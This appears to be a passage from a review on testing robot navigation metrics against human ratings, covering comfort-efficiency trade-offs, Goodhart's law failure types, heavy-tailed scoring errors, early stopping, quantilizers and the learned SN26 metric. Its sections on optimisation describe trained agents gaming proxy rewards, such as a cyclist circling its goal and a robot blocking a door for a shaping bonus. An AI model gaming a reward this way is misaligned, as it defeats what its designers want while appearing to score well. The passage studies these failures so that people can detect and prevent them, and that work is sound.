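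These results show that a team can't choose between today's predictors by ADE alone and expect people to prefer the winner. They don't show that prediction is useless. Even the best predictor was off by almost a metre on average in a very small room, and a much more accurate one might still help. The experiment also used the same basic controller for every predictor and limited the robot's speed to 0.3 m per second.

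### When efficiency and comfort part ways

Stratton and colleagues also compared the robot's movements with people's reactions. In Toulouse, people reported more discomfort when the robot moved faster and took more direct routes. At both sites, people walked faster when the robot took a longer route. Jafari and colleagues found that average comfort was 4.04 with a robot moving at 1.4 m per second and 3.56 at 2.8 m per second, with different volunteers at each speed. Measures such as SPL and time to goal reward short, quick trips, so they can also reward movement that makes people less comfortable.

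*Supportive Actions for Manipulation in Human-Robot Coworker Teams* (2020) also found this trade-off. When the robot moved blocks closer to its human coworker, people were more willing to accept it as a coworker, but it worked less efficiently. People preferred the supportive robot only when the task was hard, so the right trade-off depended on the task, even for the same team.

Efficiency and comfort can improve together. Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human–Robot Collaboration*, tested a robot that adapted its movements to the person working next to it. Teams finished 5.57% faster than with a robot that did not adapt, and people felt safer and more comfortable. A robot that avoids the person can save time for both when they would otherwise keep getting in each other's way.

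Measures of time can also stay the same while people's opinions change. In *Look Further*, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) had 42 employees of a Toyota subsidiary walk down a mock apartment hallway toward a delivery robot. One version moved to the side when the person was still 8 m away. The others kept a constant speed, slowed down or stopped at close range. People rated the early lane change safer (5.15 out of 7) and smoother (5.49) than all three alternatives, but they did not walk any faster with it, though some felt that it let them move most efficiently. The early version also passed closer to its own wall, which gave people 0.2 m more room, so timing may not be the only reason for the better ratings. At a blind corner, where the robot couldn't react early, people had no clear favourite.

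Teamwork researchers use "fluency" to mean how well a robot's actions mesh with a person's. Hoffman and Breazeal (2007), in *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency*, tested whether fluency is the same as efficiency. In a simulated factory, 32 people each built ten carts with a robot, bringing the parts while the robot fetched the tools. The robot waited to see which part arrived for half the participants, while for the rest it learned their routine and fetched the tool in advance.

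The average time to build a cart did not differ significantly between the groups, although each person's fastest cart was significantly faster with the anticipating robot. The ratings differed much more clearly. On a scale of 1 to 7, people rated the anticipating robot 5.7 for its contribution to fluency, compared with 4.1 for the other robot, and 5.0 for seeming committed to the team's success, compared with 2.8. With only 27 usable logs, the study could have missed a modest gain in average speed. Still, the average times alone would have given little reason to choose the robot that people valued more.

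Hoffman and Breazeal then looked for something in the logs that could explain the ratings. The person and the robot moved at the same time for 32% of the trial with the anticipating robot and 23% with the other. The delays between the person putting down a part and the robot using its tool on it added up to about 10 seconds per cart with the anticipating robot and 15 with the other. People spent about the same amount of time waiting with both robots.

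A measure can differ between two robots without tracking people's opinions. *MAD-TN* (2019) describes a later test in which Hoffman correlated such measures with how fluent viewers found a simulated human–robot team. Delay again did best. The person's waiting time also correlated with perceived fluency, although it had not differed in the first study. The time spent moving together did not correlate with perceived fluency.

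### Letting people choose between two robots

A similar question for robots that handle objects is whether people still prefer one of two arms that get equally far with a task. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to find out at seven universities that use the same type of robot arm. A central server assigns an evaluator two of seven controllers without revealing which ones. The evaluator arranges a scene, chooses a task and writes an instruction, then runs both controllers from closely matching starting arrangements. The evaluator gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one by their own criteria and explains the choice in writing.

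In 11% of the comparisons, the preference did not agree with the progress scores. This figure includes ties, in which both controllers had the same score but the evaluator still preferred one, so outright contradictions were rarer. The written reasons show what the scores missed:

- Both controllers closed a drawer most of the way, but one went straight for it while the other turned to some plastic food first.
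- Both moved a computer mouse, but one dropped it too early and had to pick it up again.
- Both took an object out of a bowl, but one put it on the table next to the bowl, which the evaluator found more natural.

Reasons like these can help a team improve its metrics. A program could count repeated grasps or measure time spent on the wrong objects, but it would be harder to write a formula for the natural place to put something down.

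Because evaluators choose their own tasks, the ranking method must account for task difficulty. Atreya and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model by sorting comparisons into hidden classes of tasks. If controllers A and B succeed on a class with probabilities qA and qB, the chance that A wins outright is qA × (1 − qB). On an easy task that both complete 95% of the time, that chance is less than 5%, so comparing them on it gives little evidence about which controller is better.

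To test the ranking, the researchers also had evaluators score the other five controllers on every task, for 4,284 runs in all, and ranked all seven by average progress. The ranking based on 612 paired choices matched this reference more closely than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks did. However, the same evaluators gave the progress scores used to build the reference. The match therefore shows that preferences and progress lead to much the same ranking over hundreds of tasks, but not which to trust when they differ. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both. The evaluators also worked in robotics laboratories, and someone who lived with the arm might care more than they did about a dropped mouse.

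### A procedure for testing a metric

A team can combine the strengths of these studies in one test. It should fix the metric's formula and thresholds before collecting ratings of a varied set of controllers in several scenarios. It should then calculate tau separately for each scenario and average the results. Pooling all the trials can produce a correlation even if the metric can't distinguish between two controllers in the same crowd, because a crowded scenario can lower both the distances and the ratings.

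The team can also estimate how much agreement is possible by splitting its raters into two random halves and calculating tau between them. If the halves agree at only 0.6, a metric that agrees with people at 0.55 is doing about as well as a second panel would.

A team that used ratings to choose or tune its metric needs to test the metric on different scenarios. With the data from Trepella and colleagues, for example, it could find the best subset of metrics on seven scenarios, test that subset on the eighth, and repeat this until it has tested on each scenario once. Holding out single runs would be too lenient, because runs in the same room with the same people resemble one another. For the same reason, a comfort predictor like the one from Jafari and colleagues should be tested on people whose ratings were not used to build it.

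Good agreement overall can hide poor agreement among the best controllers. Suppose people rank eight controllers from 1 to 8, and a metric gives the same order except that it reverses the top three. Of the 28 pairs, 25 are in the right order, so tau is 0.79, but among the top three it is −1. A team using this metric would avoid the bad controllers but install the third-best one instead of the best. The team should therefore also calculate tau for the highest scorers alone, using enough controllers and enough raters for each to distinguish a real disagreement from noise.

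The last check is whether the controller that scores highest on the metric is also the one people rate highest and, if not, how far apart the two ratings are. In the example, people rank the metric's top controller third. If they rate it 4.3 out of 5 and their favourite 4.4, the team loses almost nothing by trusting the metric, but if they rate it 3.1, the team loses a lot. Repeating this in each held-out scenario gives the share of scenarios with the same winner and the average loss in ratings. A metric that does well overall but fails among the top scorers is still useful for eliminating weak controllers, as long as people make the final choice.

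## Predicting what happens when a measure is optimised

A team can't tell from people's ratings of existing controllers which controller will score best on a metric after the team generates a thousand more, or what will happen if it trains a controller on the metric for ten million steps. To predict that, the team needs to know how metrics fail under optimisation pressure. Optimisation pressure is how hard someone pursues the score, whether by training on it or by keeping the best scorer among many candidates.

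Most of the theory starts from one equation:

M = G + ξ,

where M is a controller's score on the metric, G is its value on the target and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between the two. A controller can get a high M because it is good, which makes G large, or because the metric overrates it, which makes ξ large. Among ordinary controllers, ξ may vary so little that scores and ratings agree. But anyone who searches for the largest M is also searching for a large ξ.

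### Four kinds of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failure, which often occur together but have different causes.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose the hospital tests 50 versions of controller B on ten trips each and keeps the one with the largest average gap. Some versions will have met pedestrians who happened to walk close to the wall. The winner is probably both good and lucky, so its average gap will shrink when the hospital tests it again. More trips reduce the effect of luck, but the gap still misses other things that affect comfort, such as a whining motor. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, calls it the easiest kind to beat, because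 statistics can show how far to discount a high score. Discounting corrects the forecast, but it doesn't identify the better controller that noise kept from winning.

Extremal failure happens when a search leaves the range in which the metric worked. People who have seen gaps between 0.3 m and 1.2 m may well prefer the larger ones, but a search for the largest possible gap selects controller C, which parks at the wall. The team may have fitted too simple a rule, such as a straight line through ratings that level off at 1 m. Or the instrument may behave differently at the extremes. If a robot's sensor reports its maximum range whenever it loses sight of a person, the top scorer could be the controller that loses sight of people most. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal failure harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behaviour changes sharply as the search gets stronger.

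Causal failure occurs when a team raises the score by changing something that does not affect the target. Slow robots might leave wider gaps because they have more time to steer, and their slowness might also put people at ease. Gap and comfort would then correlate although neither causes the other. If the team kept the robot fast and programmed a wider swerve, the gap would grow but people would feel no better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. Longer answers may be better only because they are more informative, in which case padding them would not improve them. A team can also alter the measurement itself. In the corridor, measuring between centres instead of edges adds 0.6 m to every recorded gap without changing the pedestrian's experience.

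Adversarial failure requires somebody with different aims. A supplier that knows the hospital will buy the robot with the largest gap can offer one that keeps a wide gap but needs constant paid maintenance. Incentives can make this worse. If the hospital pays a bonus for every trip without a close pass, the supplier can split each delivery into three short trips. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed the snakes.

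The blog post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* treats regressional and extremal failures as over-optimisation mistakes that people should be able to avoid. To do so, a team has to know how much optimisation is too much, which depends on how ξ behaves.

### When optimisation is wasteful but harmless

In the simplest case, G and ξ both follow normal distributions (bell curves) and are independent of each other. Suppose the metric and the target have a correlation ρ of 0.4 across controllers, which is near the top of the range reported for personal-space measures. If a team tries n controllers and keeps the top scorer, the winner's expected value on the target is

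E[G] = ρ × E[largest of n standard normal values],

measured in standard deviations above the average controller.

| Controllers tried | Expected gain, choosing by the metric | Expected gain, choosing by the target itself |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 3.2 |

Selecting by the metric always gives 40% of the possible gain. Searching more controllers still helps, but it is a poor substitute for a better measure, since the best of 1,000 controllers by the metric is expected to be worse than the best of ten by the target. Even a panel whose ratings correlated at 0.9 with the target would gain 1.4 by judging ten controllers, slightly more than the metric gains from 1,000.

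The winner's score also greatly overstates how good the winner is. At a correlation of 0.4, differences in G account for only 16% of the variance in scores, so on average 84% of the winner's lead comes from discrepancy. Even so, searching further never does harm in this model.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normal distributions, the correlation between the measure M and the goal G among the top scorers falls toward zero, but extremely slowly.

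### When rare errors are large

A normal distribution makes very large errors almost impossible. A value five standard deviations above the average occurs about once in 3.5 million draws. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common, and they can change the result completely.

Suppose one controller in 500 triggers a logging fault that gives it the highest possible score, although it drives no better than average. Everything else is as before, and the hospital chooses at random among tied controllers.

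| Controllers tried | Chance of at least one faulty score | Expected gain, choosing by the metric |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 0.60 |
| 100 | 18% | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 0.18 |

Searching a hundred controllers works better than searching ten, but searching a thousand works worse than either. With a large enough search, the hospital would do no better than if it picked a controller at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar result for discrepancies that follow a power law, where a discrepancy of size x has probability density proportional to 1/x^β. They assume the target is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. As the score required for selection rises, the expected target first improves and then falls back to its value for a randomly chosen controller. Among controllers that score above a high enough threshold, score and target are negatively correlated.

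This reversal comes from a peculiarity of power laws. If a discrepancy is at least x, it is expected to exceed x by x/(β − 2), so larger discrepancies also tend to overshoot by more. A controller whose target value is g needs a discrepancy of at least m − g to clear a bar of m. If it does clear a high bar, its expected score is

m + (m − g)/(β − 2).

Among controllers that pass the threshold, the best (g = 1) average 16.0 and the worst (g = 0) average 16.7 when m = 10 and β = 3.5.

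Heavy-tailed errors in a metric aren't always harmful. When the target also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If exceptionally good controllers are more common than exceptionally wrong scores, the metric becomes an excellent guide to quality among the top scorers.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough limit for power-law discrepancies. Choosing a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation, can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, that share is 14%. However, the rule works only for small discrepancies. At a correlation of 0.4 it gives 230%, and a share can't exceed 100%, so the rule can't provide a safe cut-off for today's navigation metrics.

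El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation shows that a strong correlation between a metric and its target doesn't guarantee good results when the metric is optimised, either. They generated 100,000 versions of a simple program that recommends content to a simulated user, whose taste drifts toward whatever the program shows. The metric represented the user's original taste correctly but underestimated the drift. Its correlation with the target was 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 on the target, while the version with the highest metric score scored 986 on the target. They call this evidence suggestive rather than compelling. A similar feedback loop could affect robots, because people walk differently once they know a robot, and a test with recorded pedestrians doesn't include that change.

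### When errors and bad behaviour go together

These power-law results assume that ξ is independent of G, which is doubtful in the corridor. Controller C stays at the wall, which both makes it bad and earns it a high score. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They once write the equation as G = M + ξ, but their results use M = G + ξ, as here.

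When G and ξ are jointly normal, dependence makes little difference to the kind of outcome. For a high bar m,

E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of G, b is the variance of ξ and c is their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which isn't true of a metric with a correlation of 0.4 and an independent discrepancy. But the expected target rises whenever a + c is positive, and a + c is simply the covariance between target and metric. Any positive correlation is therefore enough. They call this outcome benign: the score gradually stops distinguishing among the top controllers, while the expected target keeps rising.

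In their heavy-tailed example, the discrepancy tends to be larger when the target is low. Raising the threshold m then drives the expected target toward zero, its worst possible value, instead of back to the average. The expected target falls in proportion to 1/m^(β − 1), so if β is 3, doubling the threshold cuts it to a quarter. A larger β means a somewhat lighter tail, yet here it makes the target fall faster. The danger therefore depends on both the size of the errors and whether the behaviour that inflates the metric is itself bad for people.

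*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the harmful regime is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. Whether that holds for robots depends on the tails of robot metrics. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications.

### Metrics that leave something out

A metric can also go wrong without any rare fault, because it omits something people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) introduced the model of limited resources that Neth later examined. In this model, the metric covers only some of the attributes people care about. Increasing any attribute raises both people's utility, meaning the overall value to them, and the resources used.

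Their theorem says that pursuing the metric indefinitely pushes utility below any chosen level u if two conditions hold:

- For every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, going too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The result holds whatever optimisation method the robot uses. The compactness condition is typically met when the resources spent on improvement have diminishing returns.

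For example, suppose the target for a robot is speed plus comfort, in invented units, but the metric counts only speed. The robot's design limits it to speed² + comfort² ≤ 100, and neither quantity can be negative.

| Speed (the metric) | Comfort | Speed + comfort (the target) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

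A team that starts at the top of the table and trains for speed will see real improvement at first. Past a speed of about 7.1, each gain reduces comfort by more than the extra speed is worth. The total stops falling at 10 because comfort has a floor. For a small, slow mail robot, that floor might be mild annoyance. A heavy, fast robot can injure someone, so leaving safety out of its metric is much more dangerous.

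Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system with four attributes, including advertising revenue and community well-being. Whichever two attributes they put in the metric, optimising it eventually left people worse off than at the start. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited set of measures must under-invest in the qualities those measures omit.

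Adding the missing attribute to a metric is not enough if the weights are wrong. If a metric counts both attributes but gives speed three times the weight of comfort, the top-scoring robot has a speed of 9.5 and a comfort of 3.2, for a total of 12.6. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general version of this for bounded worlds. For any efficient state, meaning one in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some metric that rewards all the right attributes ranks that state highest, however little people value it. In their example, an AI system running a restaurant optimises for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but ends up sacrificing satisfaction entirely.

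Cross and colleagues also show that a metric can agree with people in almost every case and still lead to the worst outcome when it is optimised. In their example, a program controls two railway switches, and people value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. If a metric gives the crash 1.0 but matches the other three values, a program that maximises it will choose the crash. In a world with continuous states, they prove that a metric can agree with people as closely and as often as required, short of perfectly, and still rank the worst state highest. The proof adds a thin spike to the metric at that state. This shows only that such metrics exist. Cross and colleagues say the spike is not particularly natural and that they have no estimate of how likely training is to produce one. In a robot metric, a logging fault could create a similar spike.

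Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on a suitable metric is a real gain. This is hard when nobody has a full list of what the metric omits. The second is to change the metric as conditions change. At each stage, the team optimises the attributes with the greatest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources. In the table, a small amount of resources spent on speed at first adds more than three times as much utility as the same amount spent on comfort. The two become equal at 7.1, where the team should stop. The second remedy works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for people to react, and if someone keeps asking people what they now value most.

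### Rise and fall during training

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested how often training on a proxy helps at first and then does harm. They used small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. For each world, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to create ten proxies. They then increased the optimisation pressure by making the controller act less randomly and more in line with the proxy.

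The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, and typically kept rising in the others. The drop was less severe when the controller gave most weight to immediate rewards. The experiments used a mix of small worlds and random rewards, so the 19.3% isn't an estimate for delivery robots, whose designers choose rewards deliberately. The results do show that this rise and fall can occur without heavy-tailed noise or anyone trying to cheat.

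Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation. They describe a controller by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later steps for less. These frequencies, η, are the coordinates of a point in a space, and the points for all possible controllers form a solid with flat faces. A controller's return is the sum of its frequencies weighted by the rewards, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space. The angle θ between the true and proxy rewards measures how much they disagree. When θ is zero, they rank all controllers the same way.

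In an invented two-dimensional example, the true reward is y and the proxy is x + y, so the angle between them is 45°. Each controller is a point on or below the line y = 3 − x/2, with x no greater than 4. Training starts at (0, 0) and follows the steepest rise in the proxy.

| Point | Proxy reward, x + y | True reward, y |
|---|---|---|
| Start (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the sloping wall (2, 2) | 4 | 2 |
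| Slides along it to the corner (4, 1) | 5 | 1 |

Both rewards rise until training reaches the wall. After that, training can only increase the proxy by moving along the wall, which lowers the true reward. Smaller angles make a drop in the true reward less likely. Training changes direction again at each new wall, which brings another risk of a drop.

### Stopping early

If a team knows an upper limit for θ, it can stop before any true reward within that angle would start to fall. The rule by Karwowski and colleagues is to stop at controller πᵢ if

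(J(πᵢ₊₁) − J(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ × ‖R‖,

where J is the expected return on the proxy and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, restricted to directions in which controllers can differ. The left side is how much proxy reward the next step gains for the distance it moves.

In the two-dimensional example, ‖R‖ is 1.41, so the threshold at 45° is 1.0. The first stretch gains 1.41 per unit of distance. The second gains only 0.45, which is below the threshold, so training stops at the wall, where the true reward is highest. If the team knew that θ was at most 10°, the threshold would be 0.25 and training could safely continue to the corner.

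The rule prevented a drop in all of the experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. It gave up this much because it guards against every possible true reward within the angle. If the team underestimates θ, the rule may not prevent a drop. For a real robot, estimating the frequencies takes a lot of work, and estimating θ directly requires expert judgements or some other trusted measure of the target. The rule therefore suits cases where a decline would be serious and some lost performance is acceptable.

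### Rewarding the means

Even small hints that designers add to a reward can cause severe failure. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study rewards that confuse what people want for its own sake with what merely leads to it. Their three-state example is easy to apply to the hospital.

A robot waits at its depot for an average of 100 steps until an order arrives. It then spends one step at the ward's door, where it is in the way (−1 point), and one step handing over the medicine (+20 points), before returning to the depot. Each cycle earns 19 points in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. To speed up learning, the designer changes the reward at the door from −1 to +1. Delivering now earns 21 points per cycle, or about 0.21 per step, but waiting at the door forever earns 1 per step. A robot trained on this reward will block the door and never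 deliver anything, which scores −1 per step under the original reward.

According to Marklund and colleagues, this is likely when the robot can't often return to the state people really want and can easily stay in, or return to, a state that is only useful as a step toward it. They describe cases from actual training runs. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving closer to its goal, and it learned to circle the goal indefinitely. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained a controller to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* on a reward learned from human feedback, and it stayed at the top of a ladder that it needed to pass to reach a key.

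Designers can safely add hints to a reward if the method preserves the ranking of controllers. Roughly, the robot gains reward for progress and loses the same amount when it loses ground, so going round in circles adds nothing to its total. Rewards learned from people need similar care, since someone may approve of a robot at the door only because they expect it to make the delivery.

### Choosing less than the best

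Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction q of the options instead of taking the best one. This fits the observation in *Embedded Agency* that typical outputs avoid extremal failure, while optimising too hard produces outputs outside the typical range.

The logging fault shows how picking at random from the top scorers can help. Among 1,000 controllers, about two have faulty scores, and both are in the top 10%. A random pick from those 100 controllers has a 2% chance of having a faulty score, and its expected gain is about 0.7 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for the top scorer. Without the fault, the top scorer would gain 1.3 and the random pick still about 0.7. Picking at random from the top 1% raises the expected gain with the fault to about 0.9, but one pick in five would have a faulty score.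 The best share to pick from depends on how common the faults are and how much harm they do, which a team may not know.

### Does a benchmark optimise anything?

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) counts benchmark metrics among the proxies in an AI system, along with the function it is trained on. But a proxy can cause this kind of failure only if someone acts on it. If a laboratory measures ten robots whose builders had never heard of its metric, and nobody uses the results to choose between them, a benchmark builder could rightly object that most of this discussion is about training, whereas the benchmark only measures finished robots.

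Benchmarks rarely stay free of optimisation pressure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang model optimisation as discarding all but the top scorers, and Manheim and Garrabrant treat even a pass mark as selection pressure. A hospital that buys the top scorer of three robots is therefore optimising a little. If the score has a correlation of 0.4 with the quality it is meant to measure, the expected gain in that quality is 0.3 standard deviations. If 20 teams each submit the best of 50 versions to a leaderboard, its leader is effectively the best of 1,000. After publication, other teams copy the winning design and search for improvements to it, so the pressure increases with each round. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* concludes from earlier research that the gap between a proxy and its target widens as such pressure increases.

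Selecting among finished controllers still usually puts less pressure on a metric than training does. Picking the best of a thousand controllers can exploit a flaw in the metric only if one of them already happens to do so. A learning algorithm adjusts the controller step by step toward a higher score, so it can reach behaviour that none of the thousand shows. A metric may therefore be good enough for a leaderboard but unsafe as a training reward. Leaderboard organisers can reduce the pressure by changing the scenarios regularly, keeping some measures private and limiting the number of entries per team.

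### What a team can check

Whether optimisation ends in waste or in harm depends on a few assumptions, some of which a robotics team can check much more easily than others.

| Assumption | Mild failure if | Severe failure if | Can a team check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of scoring errors | Very large errors are almost impossible | Rare errors outweigh the differences between good controllers | Only partly |
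| Link between errors and behaviour | Errors are unrelated to how well the robot behaves | The behaviour that fools the metric also harms people | Partly, by asking people about top scorers |
| Omitted attributes | They stay steady or can't get much worse | The robot can trade them away, and they can fall far | Partly, through complaints and open questions |
| Hints in the reward | The robot can't collect them repeatedly | The robot can collect them without finishing | Yes, by reading the reward and watching for loops |
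| Optimisation pressure | The team compares a few controllers | The team trains at length or searches thousands | Yes, from its own records |

The size of rare errors is the hardest to check. If one controller in 500 has a faulty score, a study of 24 randomly chosen controllers has less than a 5% chance of including one. The team would need about 1,500 controllers for a 95% chance. An ordinary study of agreement can therefore find an excellent correlation but provide almost no information about rare errors.

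Capping the score helps less than it seems to. If the hospital gives no extra credit for gaps above 1.2 m, C can't outscore a considerate robot by keeping a larger distance. But the cap doesn't limit how bad a top-scoring robot can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that ξ can have a heavy tail even if the scores don't, because the target may have a long tail on the bad side.

A more practical check is to look for errors among the controllers that optimisation selects. The team can ask people to rate the winners from searches of 10, 100 and 1,000 controllers, or versions saved at intervals during training. One winner at each stage is not enough, because in the normal model with a correlation of 0.4, the expected difference between the best of 100 and the best of 1,000 is only 0.3 standard deviations, while individual winners vary by about 0.9. Detecting such a small difference would require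 many repeated searches, but a few repeats could reveal a collapse in which the highest scorers block doors or stop delivering.

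## Training a metric on human ratings

A learned metric is meant to replace human raters when surveys would be too slow, such as during robot training. Researchers collect people's ratings of recorded trips, train a model to predict those ratings, and use it to score unrated trips. Early learned metrics scored single moments or a few seconds of movement and ignored the robot's task. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* argues that a metric should judge the whole trip in context, and introduces one called SN26.

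### How SN26 turns a trip into a score

The researchers started with 182 trips by real robots and 4,245 simulated ones. They recorded 109 of the real trips in a furnished room at Aston University and took the rest from an existing dataset. Simulation let them include driving that would be dangerous around real people. They wanted bad examples because existing recordings mostly show robots behaving well, and a model trained only on those would tend to score everything highly. They increased the total to 7,472 by removing some or all of the walls from the scenes.

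Raters watched an overhead video of a trip, read a short description of the robot's job, and moved a slider between "extremely bad" (0) and "extremely good" (1). The survey software generated the job descriptions at random, so the same movement could appear as an emergency errand or routine work.

The network that predicts the ratings needs numbers, so the researchers had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, score each job from 0 to 100 on ten questions. These include how urgent the job is compared with other tasks, how far the robot should stay from people, and how justified it would be to bump into someone.

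For every time step t, a program then assembles a list of numbers xₜ. The list contains the robot's position, speed and acceleration relative to its goal, hand-crafted measures such as collisions and distance to the nearest person, and the ten numbers for the job. A recurrent network reads these lists in order and updates an internal memory h at each step:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), and at the end ŷ = g(h_T),

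where T is the last step and ŷ is the predicted score. Training adjusts f and g to minimise the average of (ŷ − y)², where y is the rater's score. SN26 therefore still depends on formulas. What it learns from the ratings is how much each one should count and how that should change with the job, which designers otherwise have to decide for themselves.

The researchers trained the network on 90% of the rated trips, used 5% to decide when to stop training, and kept 5% for the final test. The test set has 211 trips, or about 50 minutes of movement. All variants of a trip went into the same part, so the network couldn't do well on a test trip by memorizing a near copy. The researchers did not hold out any raters or rooms, so the test doesn't show how well SN26 would do with new ones.

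### Agreement with the raters

The table gives each measure's correlation with human scores on the test set. "Fear" and "panic" are formulas that estimate the danger a robot poses to people.

| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Smallest distance to a person | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Smallest distance to an object | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| Collisions with people | −0.39 | −0.37 |
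| Collisions with objects | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Share of trip with a person within 0.4 m | −0.32 | −0.42 |
| Share of trip with a person within 0.6 m | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Share of trip with a person within 0.8 m | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| Most people within 0.4 m at once | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Most people within 0.6 m at once | −0.30 | −0.33 |
| Most people within 0.8 m at once | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| Minimum time to collision | 0.12 | 0.31 |
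| Highest "fear" | −0.34 | −0.30 |
| Highest "panic" | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Path efficiency | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Cumulative heading change | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| SN26 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

With 211 trips, a correlation weaker than about 0.14 could easily be due to chance. Path efficiency and heading change, both common in benchmarks, have correlations weaker than that.

The linear and rank correlations for smallest distance to a person seem to contradict each other. Linear correlation measures how closely the values follow a straight line, so a single extreme value can dominate it. Rank correlation uses only their order. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but trips without any people are a likely cause, if the software records a very large distance for them. For example, five trips might have smallest distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 m and ratings of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which fall on a straight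 line. Adding one trip through an empty room, with a recorded distance of 100 m and a rating of 0.5, lowers the linear correlation from 1 to 0.01 but the rank correlation only to 0.75. Ratings that level off at larger distances would also lower the linear correlation, but probably not to zero. Anyone who saw only the linear correlation in this example would wrongly conclude that raters didn't care about distance.

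SN26 agrees with raters much better than any single formula, but the comparison favors SN26 because it combines nearly all of these measures and also uses the context. A stronger baseline would be a weighted sum of the same measures, with weights fitted to the same ratings, but the paper doesn't report one. For a benchmark that ranks robots, the rank correlation of 0.68 is also more relevant than the linear correlation of 0.80. Collisions and other obvious failures may account for part of the difference between the two, since they receive very low scores that are easy to predict and that strengthen a linear correlation.

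SN26's predictions on the test set were off by an average of 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale. The average error was 0.053 on control trips, which every rater scored and the researchers kept out of training. There, the predictions were compared with the raters' average, in which individual quirks largely cancel out. If the control trips are typical, nearly 90% of the squared error on the test set comes from differences between individual raters, and better modelling could remove little of it. This estimate is rough because there were only 15 control questions.

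To find out which inputs SN26 relies on, the researchers removed one group at a time. The average error rose from 0.160 to 0.191 without the measures of personal space, and to 0.190 without either collisions or success. It rose only to 0.162 without the numbers for urgency and 0.161 without those for risk. The researchers attribute these small increases partly to inconsistent answers from the language model. But the ten job numbers also overlap, since an urgent job usually requires speed too, so the network can recover much of what one group contained from the others. Removing all ten at once would have been a better test of whether context matters.

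### The same movement in a fire, a laboratory and an office

A separate test shows that SN26 does use the context. The researchers generated 101 paths past one or three simulated people, at speeds from 0.2 to 1.6 m/s, and scored each path under four job descriptions: carrying laboratory samples of a deadly virus, looking for a fire extinguisher, checking who was in the office, and delivering fragile objects in a hospital.

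In the fire case, the slowest robot scored close to zero on every path, and passing close to people lowered scores less. In the virus-sample and fragile-object cases, SN26 gave lower scores for high speed and close passes. Slowness lowered the office robot's score less. These patterns are sensible, and a formula based only on movement can't produce them because it would give the same path the same score in all four cases. But the researchers compared the scores with their own expectations and did not collect ratings of these paths.

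### Whose ratings the model learned

Forty-nine people rated trips for SN26. The researchers dropped everyone who hadn't answered all the control questions, leaving 34. They then used weighted kappa to measure how well each person agreed with their own earlier answers and with the average of the more consistent raters. They dropped eight people for inconsistent answers and six for differing too much from the average. The paper reports that 22 raters remained, rather than 20, which is possible only if two people failed both tests.

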